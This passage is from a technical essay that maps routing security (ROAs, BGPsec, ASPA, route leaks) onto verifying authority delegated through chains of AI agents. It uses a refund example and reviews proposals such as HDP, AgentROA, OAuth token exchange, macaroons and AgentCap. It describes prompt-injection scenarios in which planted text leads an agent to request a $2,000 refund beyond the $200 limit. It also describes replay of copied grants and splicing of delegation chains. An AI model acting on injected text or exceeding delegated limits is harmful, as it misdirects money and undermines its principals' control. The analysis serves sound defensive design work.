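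| Expiry | 17:00 on the day of signing | An old copy would still work months later |
| Session | The complaint Alice is handling now | P could use the grant for a later complaint about the same order |

The grant also needs a unique number. A signature cannot show whether someone has already spent the $200, so the tool has to keep a running total for each grant.

*AIP* (2026) proposes an identity protocol for agents that use MCP and A2A, and it has a similar starting block. The person or system that begins the chain signs this block, which states their identity, the permitted capabilities, a budget ceiling, the maximum number of handovers and an expiry time. These limits apply to the whole chain.

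People rarely sign such statements by hand. Alice would press a button, and the shop's system would create the grant and sign it with its own key. The signature then proves that the system recorded an approval from Alice's account. If an intruder was using her account, or if the screen showed her $20 when the grant was for $200, the grant would still pass every check.

A root grant travels with the task, whereas a ROA sits in a public repository. Sending the grant with the task suits a private instruction that lasts an afternoon, but an agent can fail to send it. Routers generally let through announcements whose status is "not found", because so many networks have published no ROA, but the refund tool must not let through a request that arrives without a grant.

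### The Human Delegation Provenance protocol

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposed the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, a signed token that records a person's approval and travels with the task. Dalugoda works for Helixar, a company in Auckland that has released software for it. With the shop as issuer, the original version of the protocol would handle Alice's refund like this:

1. Alice approves the request, and the shop's system creates the token. It contains an identifier for her, her request in ordinary language, the session, and the times of issue and expiry. It also records whether the agents may use the network and store data, and it can list permitted tools and resources.
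2. The system converts the token into a standard sequence of bytes, so that every program that checks it later works from identical data, and signs the result with its secret key.
3. P receives the token with the task. P and each later agent add an entry describing what they are about to do, and each entry gets a signature of its own.
4. The refund tool checks the token before it acts.

In the last step, the tool makes seven checks. It checks the protocol version, the expiry time and the issuer's signature on Alice's approval. It then checks that the agents' entries are in unbroken order, have valid signatures and do not exceed the number the token allows. Finally, it compares the session in the token with the current one. If any check fails, the tool rejects the token.

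All of this works offline. The tool needs the issuer's 32-byte public key, the current session's identifier and a clock. Dalugoda estimates that checking a token with ten entries takes less than two milliseconds. Routers also avoid outside queries, but only because their networks keep a regularly refreshed local copy of every ROA. An HDP verifier needs no such database, but it must already be configured to trust the issuer's key.

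The token has fields for tools and resources but none for an amount, so Alice's $200 limit would appear only in the wording of her request. F could present the token with a call for $2,000, and all seven checks would still succeed. Dalugoda leaves it to the application to compare an action with what the person approved.

The October 2026 revision of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) goes much further, stating that a token "confers no authority" and forbidding services to grant or refuse anything because of one. It removes the checks on expiry and session before an action. It keeps five checks of the record's integrity, which an auditor can run afterwards with only the issuer's key. Dalugoda argues that any check that can refuse a request is access control, whatever it is called, and that adding a second one alongside the service's own gives attackers another way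 in.

The change makes HDP more coherent, because a record with no exact limits was a poor basis for paying out money. But HDP no longer offers the kind of root grant Alice needs. Her shop would need a separate token that the refund tool can enforce, and could use HDP to record what she asked for. For systems that already use such tokens, Dalugoda sketches a way to carry a request like Alice's inside them.

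A valid HDP token shows what the issuer recorded, which may differ from what Alice wanted. It does not prove that a refund took place, that the agents named in it knew of their entries, or that the list of entries is complete. An agent tricked by planted text can also add a genuine entry with a misleading description.

The token also cannot show that an agent used the right approval. In one of Dalugoda's examples, an agent holds one token from Alice and another from Carol, and both cover updates to the same dataset. If the agent makes a change for Carol but records it under Alice's token, the entry passes every check and fits what Alice approved, so an auditor would hold Alice responsible for it.

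### Copied grants and broad grants

Suppose P looks into the complaint and concludes that the customer is owed nothing. But the customer's shopping agent has obtained a copy of Alice's grant from a log file and presents it to the refund tool. The signature is genuine, the order is 4417 and the amount is $200, so the tool pays if it checks nothing else.

This is the agent version of a forged origin. In the Celer Bridge attack, the ROA was genuine and authorised the AS number in the announcement, but the announcement came from someone else. In both cases, the check confirms that the authority exists but not that the sender holds it. Forging an origin is easier, because AS numbers are public and the attacker only has to enter one, whereas a grant has to leak first. Such leaks may happen easily, though. Dalugoda warns that servers routinely log the part of a web request that carries an HDP token.

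An over-broad grant resembles a loose maximum length. Amazon had authorised blocks of addresses that it was not announcing, and the attacker used one. If Alice approved "refunds for this customer" to avoid a second request, the customer's agent could use her grant on orders she had never seen. The advice to authorise only what is in use also applies to her, with the same drawback: if she sets a limit of exactly $200 and return postage brings the refund to $212, P has to come back to her.

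A copied grant differs from a forged route in two ways. A forged route for a prefix that Amazon is announcing has to compete with Amazon's own route, which limits the damage. A copied grant has no competitor, and the tool will pay the first request it receives. On the other hand, a narrow grant limits the loss. The shop can lose at most $200 on this one, whereas the size of the prefix in the Celer Bridge attack did not affect how much money its users lost.

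### Tying a grant to its holder

A tool can reject copied grants if each one is tied to its holder's key, and OAuth has two established ways of doing this.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) checks each request separately. The agent creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the access token. With each request, the agent sends the token and a small proof that it has just signed with the secret key. The proof contains the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service verifies the signature and checks that the key matches the fingerprint in the token. A thief who copies the token cannot sign a new proof. A stolen proof works only for the same type of request at the same address, usually for a very short time, and not at all if the service remembers the unique numbers of proofs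 it has already accepted.

TLS is the encryption behind secure websites, where normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and proves, when the connection opens, that it has the matching secret key. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, and the service rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that used a different one.

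With either method, the customer's agent could present Alice's grant but could not show that it was P. Some token formats designed for delegation build in the same rule. UCAN, for example, requires the chain of delegations to end at whoever makes the request, as Dalugoda notes. Plain bearer tokens remain common partly because signing is a burden. The first version of OAuth required every client to sign its requests, but developers found this hard to get right, and the second version dropped the requirement.

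The protection works only if P alone can use P's secret key. An attacker who steals both the key and the grant can impersonate P, and if several agents on one server share a key, each can use the others' grants. The program around the model should hold the key and keep it out of the model's context, where planted text could cause the model to reveal it. Even then, the program will sign a proof for a call that planted text caused, because the request does come from P. A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the request body, where the amount would normally be, so the tool still has to check the $2,000 against Alice's limit.

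Alice's grant also names P, but the agent that calls the refund tool is F. If the tool required P's key, it would reject F as well as the thief. Before F can use the grant, P has to sign a statement passing the job to R, and R has to sign one passing it to F.

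## Proving who passed the instruction on

The statements that P and R sign when they hand over the refund request are path evidence, a record that lets an outsider check which parties passed an instruction from its origin to whoever acts on it. Proof of origin lets the refund tool confirm that Alice approved a refund, but not whether the request came through P and R or through an agent that nobody asked to take part.

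Path evidence can show which agent first passed on the $2,000 figure, and so which company is responsible for it. It can also reveal that someone added an agent to the chain, or removed one to hide its involvement. If R's company reports a stolen key, the shop can find the requests that passed through R and stop only those.

Routing has had a standard for path evidence since 2017, though almost nobody uses it.

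### How BGPsec signs a path

In the Celer Bridge theft, the attacker's path ended in one of Amazon's AS numbers, and nothing in BGP required Amazon to confirm that it had sent the route. BGPsec, an extension to BGP defined in *BGPsec Protocol Specification* (Lepinski and Sriram, 2017), adds that confirmation by having every network on the path sign the route before passing it on.

Each participating network needs a router certificate in the RPKI, which ties a public key to its AS number. The hosting company's route then travels like this:

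1. AS 64500 prepares to announce 198.51.100.0/22 to AS 64501. It signs the prefix, its own AS number and the number of the network it is sending to, 64501.
2. AS 64501 decides to pass the route to AS 64502. It adds its own number to the path and signs the whole record so far, including AS 64500's signature, together with the number 64502.
3. AS 64502 checks the newest signature first. It looks up AS 64501's public key in the RPKI data and confirms that AS 64501 signed this record for AS 64502.
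4. It then checks AS 64500's signature in the same way. This time the recipient's number has to be 64501, the next network in the path.
5. If every signature passes, the result is "valid". A single failure normally makes it "not valid". As with ROV, the operator decides what to do with the result.

AS 64502 still has to compare the origin with the ROAs, because the signatures show that AS 64500 sent the route but not that it had the right to originate the prefix.

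The signature covers the recipient's number to prevent another network from reusing a copied announcement. Suppose AS 64500 signed only the prefix and its own number. AS 64510 could obtain a copy of the signed announcement, add itself and present the path "64510 64500", as if AS 64500 had sent it the route directly. When the signature also covers the recipient's number, the copy doesn't work, because AS 64500 signed for AS 64501 and the path shows AS 64510 as the recipient.

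Deleting a hop causes the same mismatch. If AS 64502 removes AS 64501 to make its route look shorter, the origin's signature still covers 64501. To forge the Celer path under BGPsec, the attacker would have needed a signature from AS 14618 addressed to AS 209243, if the networks receiving the route required signatures.

According to Lepinski and Sriram, the signer of a BGPsec route asserts only that it received the route with this path and chose to send it to the named neighbour. It does not vouch for the earlier signatures. A router may pass on a route whose earlier signatures failed verification, but it should leave the bad signatures in place. Removing them would turn a "not valid" route into an unsigned one, which networks further along might accept. Every network therefore has to check the whole path for itself.

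Some kinds of cheating remain possible. Two networks that are not neighbours can collude by sending a signed route through a private tunnel, so that the path shows a direct connection between them. A network can also hide the origin's withdrawal of a route, or replay an old announcement. A route leak would also pass the signature check, since the leaking network did receive the route and chose to send it on. ASPA, a scheme in which networks publish signed lists of their providers, is meant to catch leaks.

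### Why almost nobody runs BGPsec

BGPsec had no production deployment in May 2025, according to *BGPsec* (2025), an article by the Dutch research group SIDN Labs on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. One reason is the number of signatures it requires. A BGPsec message can announce only one prefix, and its signature is valid for only one neighbouring network, whereas an ordinary BGP message can announce many prefixes and go to many neighbours unchanged. With BGPsec, a network that passes 1,000 prefixes to 50 neighbours has to produce 50,000 signatures.

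The receiving router has to store those signatures and check one for each network on the path. When a router certificate expires or its issuer revokes it, every router holding routes signed with the certificate's key has to check them again. Lepinski and Sriram allow a router to postpone checks during a surge of messages and to skip them for routes it would not choose anyway.

Equipment is another obstacle. SIDN Labs knew of no hardware router that supported BGPsec, and none of the five regional registries' hosted repositories could publish router certificates at the time. The group tested five software routers, which were all offshoots of other projects and between two and ten years old. All five could produce signatures, but one could do so only after the testers patched it.

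Checking signatures went less well. A router called FRR accepted a signature made with any key in the RPKI data, even one that belonged to a different network, which defeats the purpose of signing a path. FRR also crashed when it received a BGPsec message from another of the five, BIRD. SIDN Labs judged the software good enough for experiments but far from ready for production.

The greatest difficulty is that early adopters gain little. If AS 64501 does not support BGPsec, AS 64500 has to send it an unsigned announcement. AS 64502 cannot then sign the route, because the standard forbids routers to add BGPsec signatures to a route that arrived without them. BGPsec therefore protects routes only within unbroken groups of participating neighbours. APNIC's *BGP topics from IETF 126* (2026) concludes that the mechanism works only with comprehensive deployment and gives this as one reason for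 its poor uptake.

ROAs do not have this problem, because a distant network can check a route's origin even if no network in between takes part. A company that publishes a ROA benefits as soon as anyone checks it, but to benefit from signing its paths it has to wait for its neighbours to take part, and then for their neighbours to do so.

### The actor claim in OAuth

Agents can already record a path with OAuth token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues. An agent sends an authorisation server a token identifying the person the work is for, and can add a second identifying the party doing the work. The server checks them and issues a new token for the next service. The new token can contain an "act" claim, a field identifying the party now acting, and one act claim can contain another.

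Once P, R and F have each exchanged a token in turn, the shop's server could issue this one to F:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "shop-refund-tool",
  "exp": 1796490000,
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "refund",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-F",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-R",
      "act": {
        "sub": "agent-P"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first five fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the expiry time in seconds since 1970, the person whose authority F is using, and the kind of access. The outermost act claim identifies F, the current actor. R and P follow, with the earliest agent nested most deeply. An AS path lists networks in the same order, from the latest back to the origin.

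Under the standard, the refund tool must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the call. Earlier agents are "informational only", so a tool that follows the standard cannot refuse the refund on the grounds that an outside company's agent, R, was in the chain. The shop can still refuse on those grounds one step earlier, when its authorisation server decides whether to issue F's token.

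This caution makes sense because P and R have signed nothing in the token. The shop's authorisation server signs all of it, so the tool's only evidence that P and R took part is the server's signature. The server may have copied their entries from an earlier token. An anonymous note sent to the IETF's OAuth mailing list, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, describes how an agent could combine tokens from separate chains and obtain a correctly signed record of a handover that never happened.

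Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide how to arrange trust and even whether to sign tokens, but they define an optional field, "may_act", that names who may become the actor. If Alice's original token named P in this field, the server could refuse to let R exchange it. This resembles AS 64500 signing the number 64501, but it covers only one step.

The new token issued in an exchange also does not depend on the old one. If the shop cancels the token Alice gave to P, the token that F holds does not automatically stop working. The shop could see from the act claim that P was involved, but it would need some other mechanism to extend the cancellation to F's token.

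Several engineers want to tighten these rules. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard permits nested actors but does not define how different systems should preserve, extend or validate the chain. Their draft defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a common way to describe actors across several kinds of OAuth token.

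### AgentROA

In AgentROA, which Michalak modelled on the RPKI's origin records for routing, every agent signs its own handovers. The draft compares its signed envelope to a ROA, its border gateway to a border router, and its record of each handover to path validation. The main idea it takes from routing is to separate the system that issues authority from the program that enforces it, so that enforcement does not depend on trusting the agent.

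The scheme uses three signed objects:

| Object | Signer | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The authorising organisation, at the start of a session | The agent, the tools it may use, an expiry time, the number of handovers allowed, whether work may leave the organisation, a fingerprint of the policy in force and, optionally, a spending limit |
| Route attestation | The agent handing over the work, at each handover | Both agents, the tools passed on and a fingerprint of the previous object in the chain |
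| Execution receipt | The gateway, at each decision | The tool requested, the decision, and fingerprints of the call's details, the policy and the whole chain |

In the refund example, the shop would issue an envelope for P. P would sign an attestation handing the work to R, and R would sign one for F. F would present the whole chain with its call to the refund tool. The gateway runs separately from the agents and takes seven steps:

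1. It intercepts the call, which must come with an envelope or a chain.
2. It checks the envelope's signature, confirms that the policy has not changed since the envelope was issued and that the session is still active, and looks for evidence about the device if the policy demands it.
3. It checks that the requested tool is among those permitted.
4. If agents have handed the work on, it checks that no handover widened the authority.
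5. It produces and signs a receipt, whether it allows the call or not.
6. It forwards the call to the tool or returns an error.
7. It writes the receipt to a local store and, if the operator has set one up, to a log that outsiders can inspect.

Another passage in the draft requires the gateway to save the receipt before it forwards a call. That order is safer because if the gateway forwarded the call first, a crash before it saved the receipt could leave a payment without one.

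The draft is inconsistent about who signs the envelope. According to its routing analogy and its signing rules, the authorising entity does. A sample envelope carries the signature of a policy engine, the program that issues envelopes for the organisation. But the second of the seven steps checks the signature against the agent's own registered key. Taken literally, that step would reject a proper envelope and accept one that P had written for itself.

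This is probably a slip, because the design makes no sense if agents can set their own limits. Even if it is, the signature is the shop's, not Alice's. The envelope can refer to a separate signed approval, but it doesn't have to.

The draft also has a gap that BGPsec closes. Each attestation names the agent receiving the work, but the procedure as written doesn't check that this agent signed the next attestation. Another registered agent with a copy of P's attestation could sign the handover to F in R's place, and the gateway would find valid signatures, matching fingerprints and no widened authority. Comparing the named recipient with the next signer, as routers do with the next AS number, would fix this. The draft's rule against replays rejects an envelope that the gateway has already seen in the same session. That might catch the copy, but as written it would also reject an honest agent's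 second call.

The procedure also would not stop the $2,000 refund, because it compares the spending limits in successive handovers with each other but never with the amount in the call. If the shop's envelope allowed the refund tool and set a limit of $200, F's call for $2,000 would still pass. The receipt's fingerprint of the call would at least help the shop prove afterwards which amount F had requested.

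This individual draft, written solely by Michalak of Nivalto, expired without adoption by an IETF working group. The latest revision dates from April 2026 and reports no tests. The draft is most useful as a detailed attempt to apply the routing model to agents, including where the attempt goes wrong.

### Two signatures for each handover

A stolen key changes what a signed handover proves. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares three ways of recording handovers between companies that host agents, and examines what a thief could do with one company's key.

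In the simplest design, each agent's company signs a record that contains a fingerprint of the previous agent's record. A thief who steals the signing key of agent F's company can write a record claiming that agent R gave F a job, add the fingerprint of a genuine record from R, and sign the result. The forged record passes every check, although R never dealt with F. A second design condenses the whole chain into one fingerprint but has the same weakness because R's company still signs nothing about the handover.

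In the third design, both companies sign the same description of the handover. The sender's signature shows that R's company authorised it, so the thief would need a second key. The recipient's signature shows that F's company accepted the job, so R cannot falsely claim that F took it. BGPsec also gets the sender's consent, because the sender signs a message that includes the recipient's number.

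Liu and Yu call this record a co-signed directed acyclic graph, which is a set of records joined by one-way links that never loop back. A single list could not represent delegation that branches, as when P gives one part of a job to R and another to a different agent, and later combines the results. An investigator still checks one path at a time, from the first record to the one in question.

The system also keeps evidence of what each agent produced. Each company's software, which the model cannot control, signs a fingerprint of the exact output it releases. If R sends F an instruction to refund $2,000, R's company cannot later produce a different message and claim that R sent that one instead.

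Liu and Yu tested their verifier with 27,000 altered records. They inserted records with no proper parent, cut records out of the middle of a chain, moved them between chains, rewrote earlier ones and gave one parent too many children. The verifier rejected them all. Because Liu and Yu chose the alterations themselves, this shows only that the code follows its own rules, and they claim no more than that.

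Liu and Yu also ran a small working system in which one agent delegated a task to another over A2A, and the second agent called an MCP tool and used a language model to write its answer. All 30 tasks with co-signed records passed verification. When they forged a handover using only the second agent's key, the simplest design accepted it and the co-signed design rejected it. The services represented separate companies but ran on one computer.

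Tasks averaged 813.1 milliseconds with co-signed records and 770.8 without evidence. The simplest design averaged 826.2 even though it does less work, so chance probably explains part of these differences. The language model alone took 681.3 milliseconds. In a separate test on Amazon's cloud, without a model or encrypted connections, creating the evidence took about 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took about 5.

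The objection that BGPsec requires too much computation is therefore much weaker here. An agent that waits most of a second for a model can take a few more milliseconds to handle signatures, whereas a router has to process hundreds of thousands of routes. A more serious problem is that the sender's company has to be online to add its signature. If it refuses or does not answer, the handover fails.

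Liu and Yu claim that their records help with audits and with assigning responsibility, but explicitly do not claim that they prevent prompt injection. The company's software signs whatever the agent releases, so if planted text leads R to send a false instruction, that instruction will carry a genuine signature. Also, in the working system, the first agent's company signed only after the second agent had called its tool and written its answer. If that tool had issued refunds, the money would already have moved.

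Two colluding companies can also record a handover that never happened, as can anyone who steals both their keys. The verifier needs a controlled list of companies whose keys it accepts, because otherwise an attacker could register a new company.

### A false instruction with genuine signatures

Suppose the shop adopts co-signed handovers and requires the tool to check them before it pays. Alice signs her grant, and P and R both sign the first handover. As before, R's model takes the planted line in the order history as fact, and R tells F to refund $2,000. R and F both sign that handover. Nobody has stolen a key, and no agent is missing from the record.

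Every signature passes, so the tool can establish that Alice started the job, that it went through P and R, and that R sent F a message about $2,000. The signatures do not show whether the message is true, because R's company has vouched only that R sent it.

BGPsec would expose a network in R's position that altered the prefix, because every signature on the path covers the same prefix and changing it would break the earlier ones. But R's job is to write a new message. P's signature on the original and R's signature on the new message are both valid whether or not R's message is a fair reading of P's.

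The tool could still refuse the $2,000 by comparing it with Alice's grant. But if the planted line only said, falsely, that the parcel never arrived, that comparison would give the tool no reason to refuse $200.

An investigator could follow the signed records back to R, where the false statement entered the chain. Whoever wrote the delivery note signed nothing, so they do not appear in those records. R's signed output shows what R sent but not what it had read, so R's company would need its own logs to find the note. If the shop revoked R's key instead, it would lose an agent that had repeated the order history, and its replacement would read the same note.

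## Keeping delegated authority within its limits

Whoever announced Amazon's addresses in 2018 had no right to them. The refund chain can fail differently. Alice did start the job and P did pass it to R, but an instruction to refund $2,000 exceeds the $200 she allowed. Checking who holds authority doesn't catch this, so the refund tool also has to check the limits of that authority and whether each agent stayed within them.

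### Route leaks

Routing has a similar failure, called a route leak, which started the AS 7007 outage. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a route leak as "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope".

A route's intended scope usually depends on who pays whom. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet. Two peers exchange traffic between their own customers, normally without payment. A network announces its own routes and its customers' routes to all its neighbours, but it should pass a route from a provider or a peer only to its customers. If it passes such a route to another provider, it offers to carry traffic between networks that may be far larger than itself.

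Sriram and colleagues describe six types of route leak. In the simplest, a customer with two providers learns a route from one and passes it to the other. The prefix and path are both accurate. The second provider often chooses the leaked route because it prefers routes from customers to routes from peers.

### Verizon, June 2019

DQE Communications (AS 33154), an internet provider in Pennsylvania, used a route optimiser, a program that splits prefixes into smaller blocks so that a network can steer its own traffic more precisely. The optimiser split Cloudflare's 104.20.0.0/20, for example, into two /21 blocks. DQE announced the routes for these smaller blocks to a customer, Allegheny Technologies (AS 396531), which passed them to its other provider, Verizon (AS 701). Verizon announced them to the rest of the internet.

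Routers chose the smaller blocks and sent traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon and other large services to three networks that could not carry it all. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet Offline Today* reports that the company lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point. *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (Levy, 2019) uses public routing records to date the leak from 10:34 to 12:39 UTC on 24 June, and cites a count of about 2,400 affected networks.

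The leaked routes correctly named Cloudflare (AS 13335) as the origin, but Cloudflare had never announced the /21 blocks. Its ROAs set a maximum length of 20, so ROV would have marked these routes invalid. AT&T, which already rejected invalid routes, had no disruption. Telia and NTT avoided the leak with a simpler filter that rejects a route from one of the largest carriers if another of them appears further along the path.

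Cloudflare blamed Verizon's missing filters on "sloppiness or laziness". Job Snijders of NTT, quoted in *BGP super-blunder*, described a "cascading catastrophic failure both in process and technologies". His description fits better, because DQE and Allegheny could each have stopped the routes before they reached Verizon.

If the optimiser had left the prefixes whole, ROV would not have flagged Cloudflare's routes. Engineers have designed two other checks for such leaks.

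### The Only-to-Customer mark

Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, in *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages*, define a mark that travels with a route and means that it may go only to customers from then on. When two routers connect, each states whether it is the customer, the provider or a peer, and they refuse the connection if the answers conflict. Leaving aside the shared servers at internet exchanges, each router then follows these rules:

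1. If a marked route arrives from a customer, reject it as a leak.
2. If a marked route arrives from a peer and the mark contains another network's number, reject it.
3. If an unmarked route arrives from a provider or a peer, add a mark with that neighbour's AS number.
4. Before sending an unmarked route to a customer or a peer, add a mark with the router's own AS number.
5. Never send a marked route to a provider or a peer.

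If Allegheny had followed the rules in 2019, its router would have marked DQE's routes on arrival and then withheld them from Verizon. If DQE and Verizon had followed the rules but Allegheny had not, DQE would have added the mark and Verizon would have rejected the routes.

The mark is not signed. A network can delete it and then leak the route, as Azimov and colleagues acknowledge, so the mark protects mainly against mistakes.

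### Signed lists of providers

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) uses records that the leaking network cannot alter. Each AS publishes a signed list of its providers in the RPKI. An AS with no providers lists only AS 0, a number that belongs to no network.

Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, a draft standard, set out how a router uses the lists. A route that arrives from a customer or a peer should have moved from customer to provider at every earlier step, so the router checks each step:

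1. It confirms that the newest number in the path belongs to the neighbour that sent the route, and ignores immediate repeats of a number.
2. Starting at the origin, it takes each pair of adjacent networks and looks for the later one in the earlier one's list of providers.
3. If any network has published a list that omits the next network, the path is "invalid".
4. If no list rules out a step but some network has published no list, the result is "unknown".
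5. If the lists confirm every step, the path is "valid".

Suppose that in 2019 Cloudflare had listed the carrier Level 3 (AS 3356) as a provider, Level 3 had declared that it had none, and Verizon was checking. DQE and Allegheny had published nothing. Verizon could have received Cloudflare's route by either of these paths:

| Path received by Verizon | Steps from the origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
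| "3356 13335", from Level 3 | Cloudflare to Level 3: listed as a provider | Valid |
| "396531 33154 3356 13335", from Allegheny | Cloudflare to Level 3: listed. Level 3 to DQE: not a provider. DQE to Allegheny: no list | Invalid |

Level 3's list alone would have exposed the leak, whether or not Cloudflare had published one.

A route that arrives from a provider may climb from customers to providers and then descend to customers. The router measures the climb from the origin and the descent towards itself, and rejects the path if the top of the climb and the start of the descent are more than one step apart. APNIC's *ASPA at APNIC* (2026) gives an example of a route that goes from a provider down to a customer and up to another provider. The second provider does not check the path, but one of its customers does and rejects the route.

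ASPA can also catch forged origins. In the Celer Bridge theft, the path showed QuickHostUk next to Amazon's AS 14618. A list signed by Amazon would presumably have omitted QuickHostUk, and a carrier that checked the list could have rejected the route.

A provider can still forge paths in the routes it sends to its own customers, although Azimov and colleagues think contracts make this unlikely. ASPA does not stop a network from starting a leak, so their draft recommends using the Only-to-Customer mark as well.

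### Attenuation in the refund chain

A route's limits concern where it may go, and a grant's limits concern what an agent may do with it. Attenuation is the rule that each hop may narrow the authority it received and may never widen it:

scope(n) ⊆ scope(n−1)

Here scope(n) is the set of tool calls that the authority permits after n handovers between agents, and ⊆ means that every call in the first set is also in the second. Alice's grant to P is scope(0). If every handover follows the rule, whatever F receives must lie within Alice's grant.

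| Limit | Alice to P, scope(0) | P to R, scope(1) | R to F, scope(2) | A handover that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $200 | Up to $200 | Up to $150 | Up to $2,000 |
| Order | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 | Any order by this customer |
| Recipient of the money | The card used for the order | The same card | The same card | Another account |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 16:00 | 15:30 | 18:00 |
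| Further handovers | 2 | 1 | 0 | F passes the job on |

The rule does not apply to the field naming the agent that may use the grant, since that name has to change from P to R to F. For that field, the tool checks that the agent named in one handover signed the next.

Comparing each handover with the previous one doesn't limit the total. P could give R and another agent $200 each, and each handover on its own would be within Alice's grant. The tool's running total for Alice's grant has to cover both.

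R's job is only to read records, but it also has to hold permission to pay refunds because it cannot pass on authority it lacks. P could avoid this by asking R for the order history and delegating the refund directly to F.

In routing, narrowing is not always safe. Each /21 from DQE's optimiser lay within Cloudflare's /20, so it would satisfy the subset rule, but it attracted the traffic because it was smaller. A lower refund limit does not attract requests in this way.

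### Tokens that holders can only narrow

*Macaroons* (2014), a paper from Google, introduced a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. The token relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code.

For Alice's refund, the shop has a secret key K. The codes form a chain, each serving as the key for the next:

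- s0 = HMAC(K, the token's identifier)
- s1 = HMAC(s0, "order 4417, at most $200, before 17:00")
- s2 = HMAC(s1, "before 16:00")
- s3 = HMAC(s2, "at most $150")

The shop computes s0 and s1, then gives P the identifier, the first restriction and s1. P adds the earlier expiry and gives R the longer list with s2 in place of s1. R adds the lower amount and gives F the full list with s3.

The refund tool knows K, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with s3. If F deletes "at most $150", it needs s2 to match the shorter list, but it cannot compute s2 from s3. F can add "at most $2,000", but this doesn't raise the limit because the tool enforces every restriction on the list. Madden (2024), in slides on macaroons, gives the same rule for expiry times, so the earliest one applies.

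However, any tool that can check a macaroon also has the key to create one. Biscuit, a later open-source format, solves this with public keys. The issuer signs the first block of restrictions together with a new public key and gives the holder the matching secret key. To add a block, the holder signs it with that secret key and includes another new public key. It then passes on the token with only the newest secret key. The tool checks the chain with the issuer's public key, which cannot create tokens. To delete the last block, an agent would need the previous secret key, which it never received.

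P still has its own, less restricted copy in either format. The added restrictions also don't prove that P or R wrote them, so the shop would still need signed handovers to investigate a bad payment. Madden gives the lack of a formal standard as one reason not to use macaroons. The lack of a standard matters when the agents belong to different companies, because the companies have to agree on what each restriction means.

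### Checking a chain from leaf to root

Like the broker that Dantuluri and Sundi tested, AgentCap puts a program between agents and their tools. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, designed it for MCP. A policy engine, separate from the model, issues a short-lived token for each approved call. An agent may delegate its token only under these conditions:

- The action and the resource stay the same.
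- The budget and the expiry time stay the same or shrink.
- The number of further handovers goes down.

The budget is a number of calls, so a limit of $200 would need a rule of its own. When the last agent requests a tool, a gateway checks the chain from that agent's token, the leaf, back to the policy engine's token, the root:

1. It confirms that the token belongs to this agent, covers the requested call, has not expired and has budget left.
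2. It verifies the signature of the agent that delegated the token, compares the limits with a copy of the parent token's limits, and checks that nobody has revoked the token.
3. It repeats these checks for each earlier handover.
4. It verifies the policy engine's signature on the root token.

If any check fails, the gateway rejects the call. It never relies on an earlier result, so revoking P's token would stop F's next call. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds.

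AgentCap also checks where sensitive details came from. If a payment's account number appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent read, the policy engine rejects the request.

Suresh and Gao tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 949 attacked cases. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 45.63% of cases without a defence and in 5.09% with AgentCap. With GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.23% to zero. The completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks were aimed only at producing a false written answer, which a gateway in front of tools does not check. Others used details that the policy did not protect.

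Each of these figures comes from a single run and is weak evidence about delegation, because the system's other checks could account for most of the improvement. The direct evidence on delegation is that AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session, in scenarios that Suresh and Gao built themselves. They leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work, but the refund chain needs it because R belongs to another company.

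### The confused deputy

Programs misused genuine authority on someone else's behalf long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a shared computer at the company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing records were also stored. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

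Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, and no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. His solution is a capability, an object that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file but could not give it one for the billing file, because the user would not have one.

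F is in much the same position, because it receives an amount from R just as the compiler received a file name. F's standing permission would allow the $2,000 refund, but authority passed down the chain from Alice would not.

Attenuation does not stop an unwanted $150 refund, such as one based on a false claim that the parcel never arrived, because the call is within every scope in the chain. Alice authorised a refund of up to $200 and left the agents to work out how much the shop owed. In Hardy's example, by contrast, the user had no right to the billing file, so limiting the compiler to the user's authority would have stopped him.

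AgentCap's check on sensitive details would not help much here. The $150 could come from the order's price, which the shop trusts. The false statement is about the parcel, and the refund call has no field for that.

### Limits on a whole session

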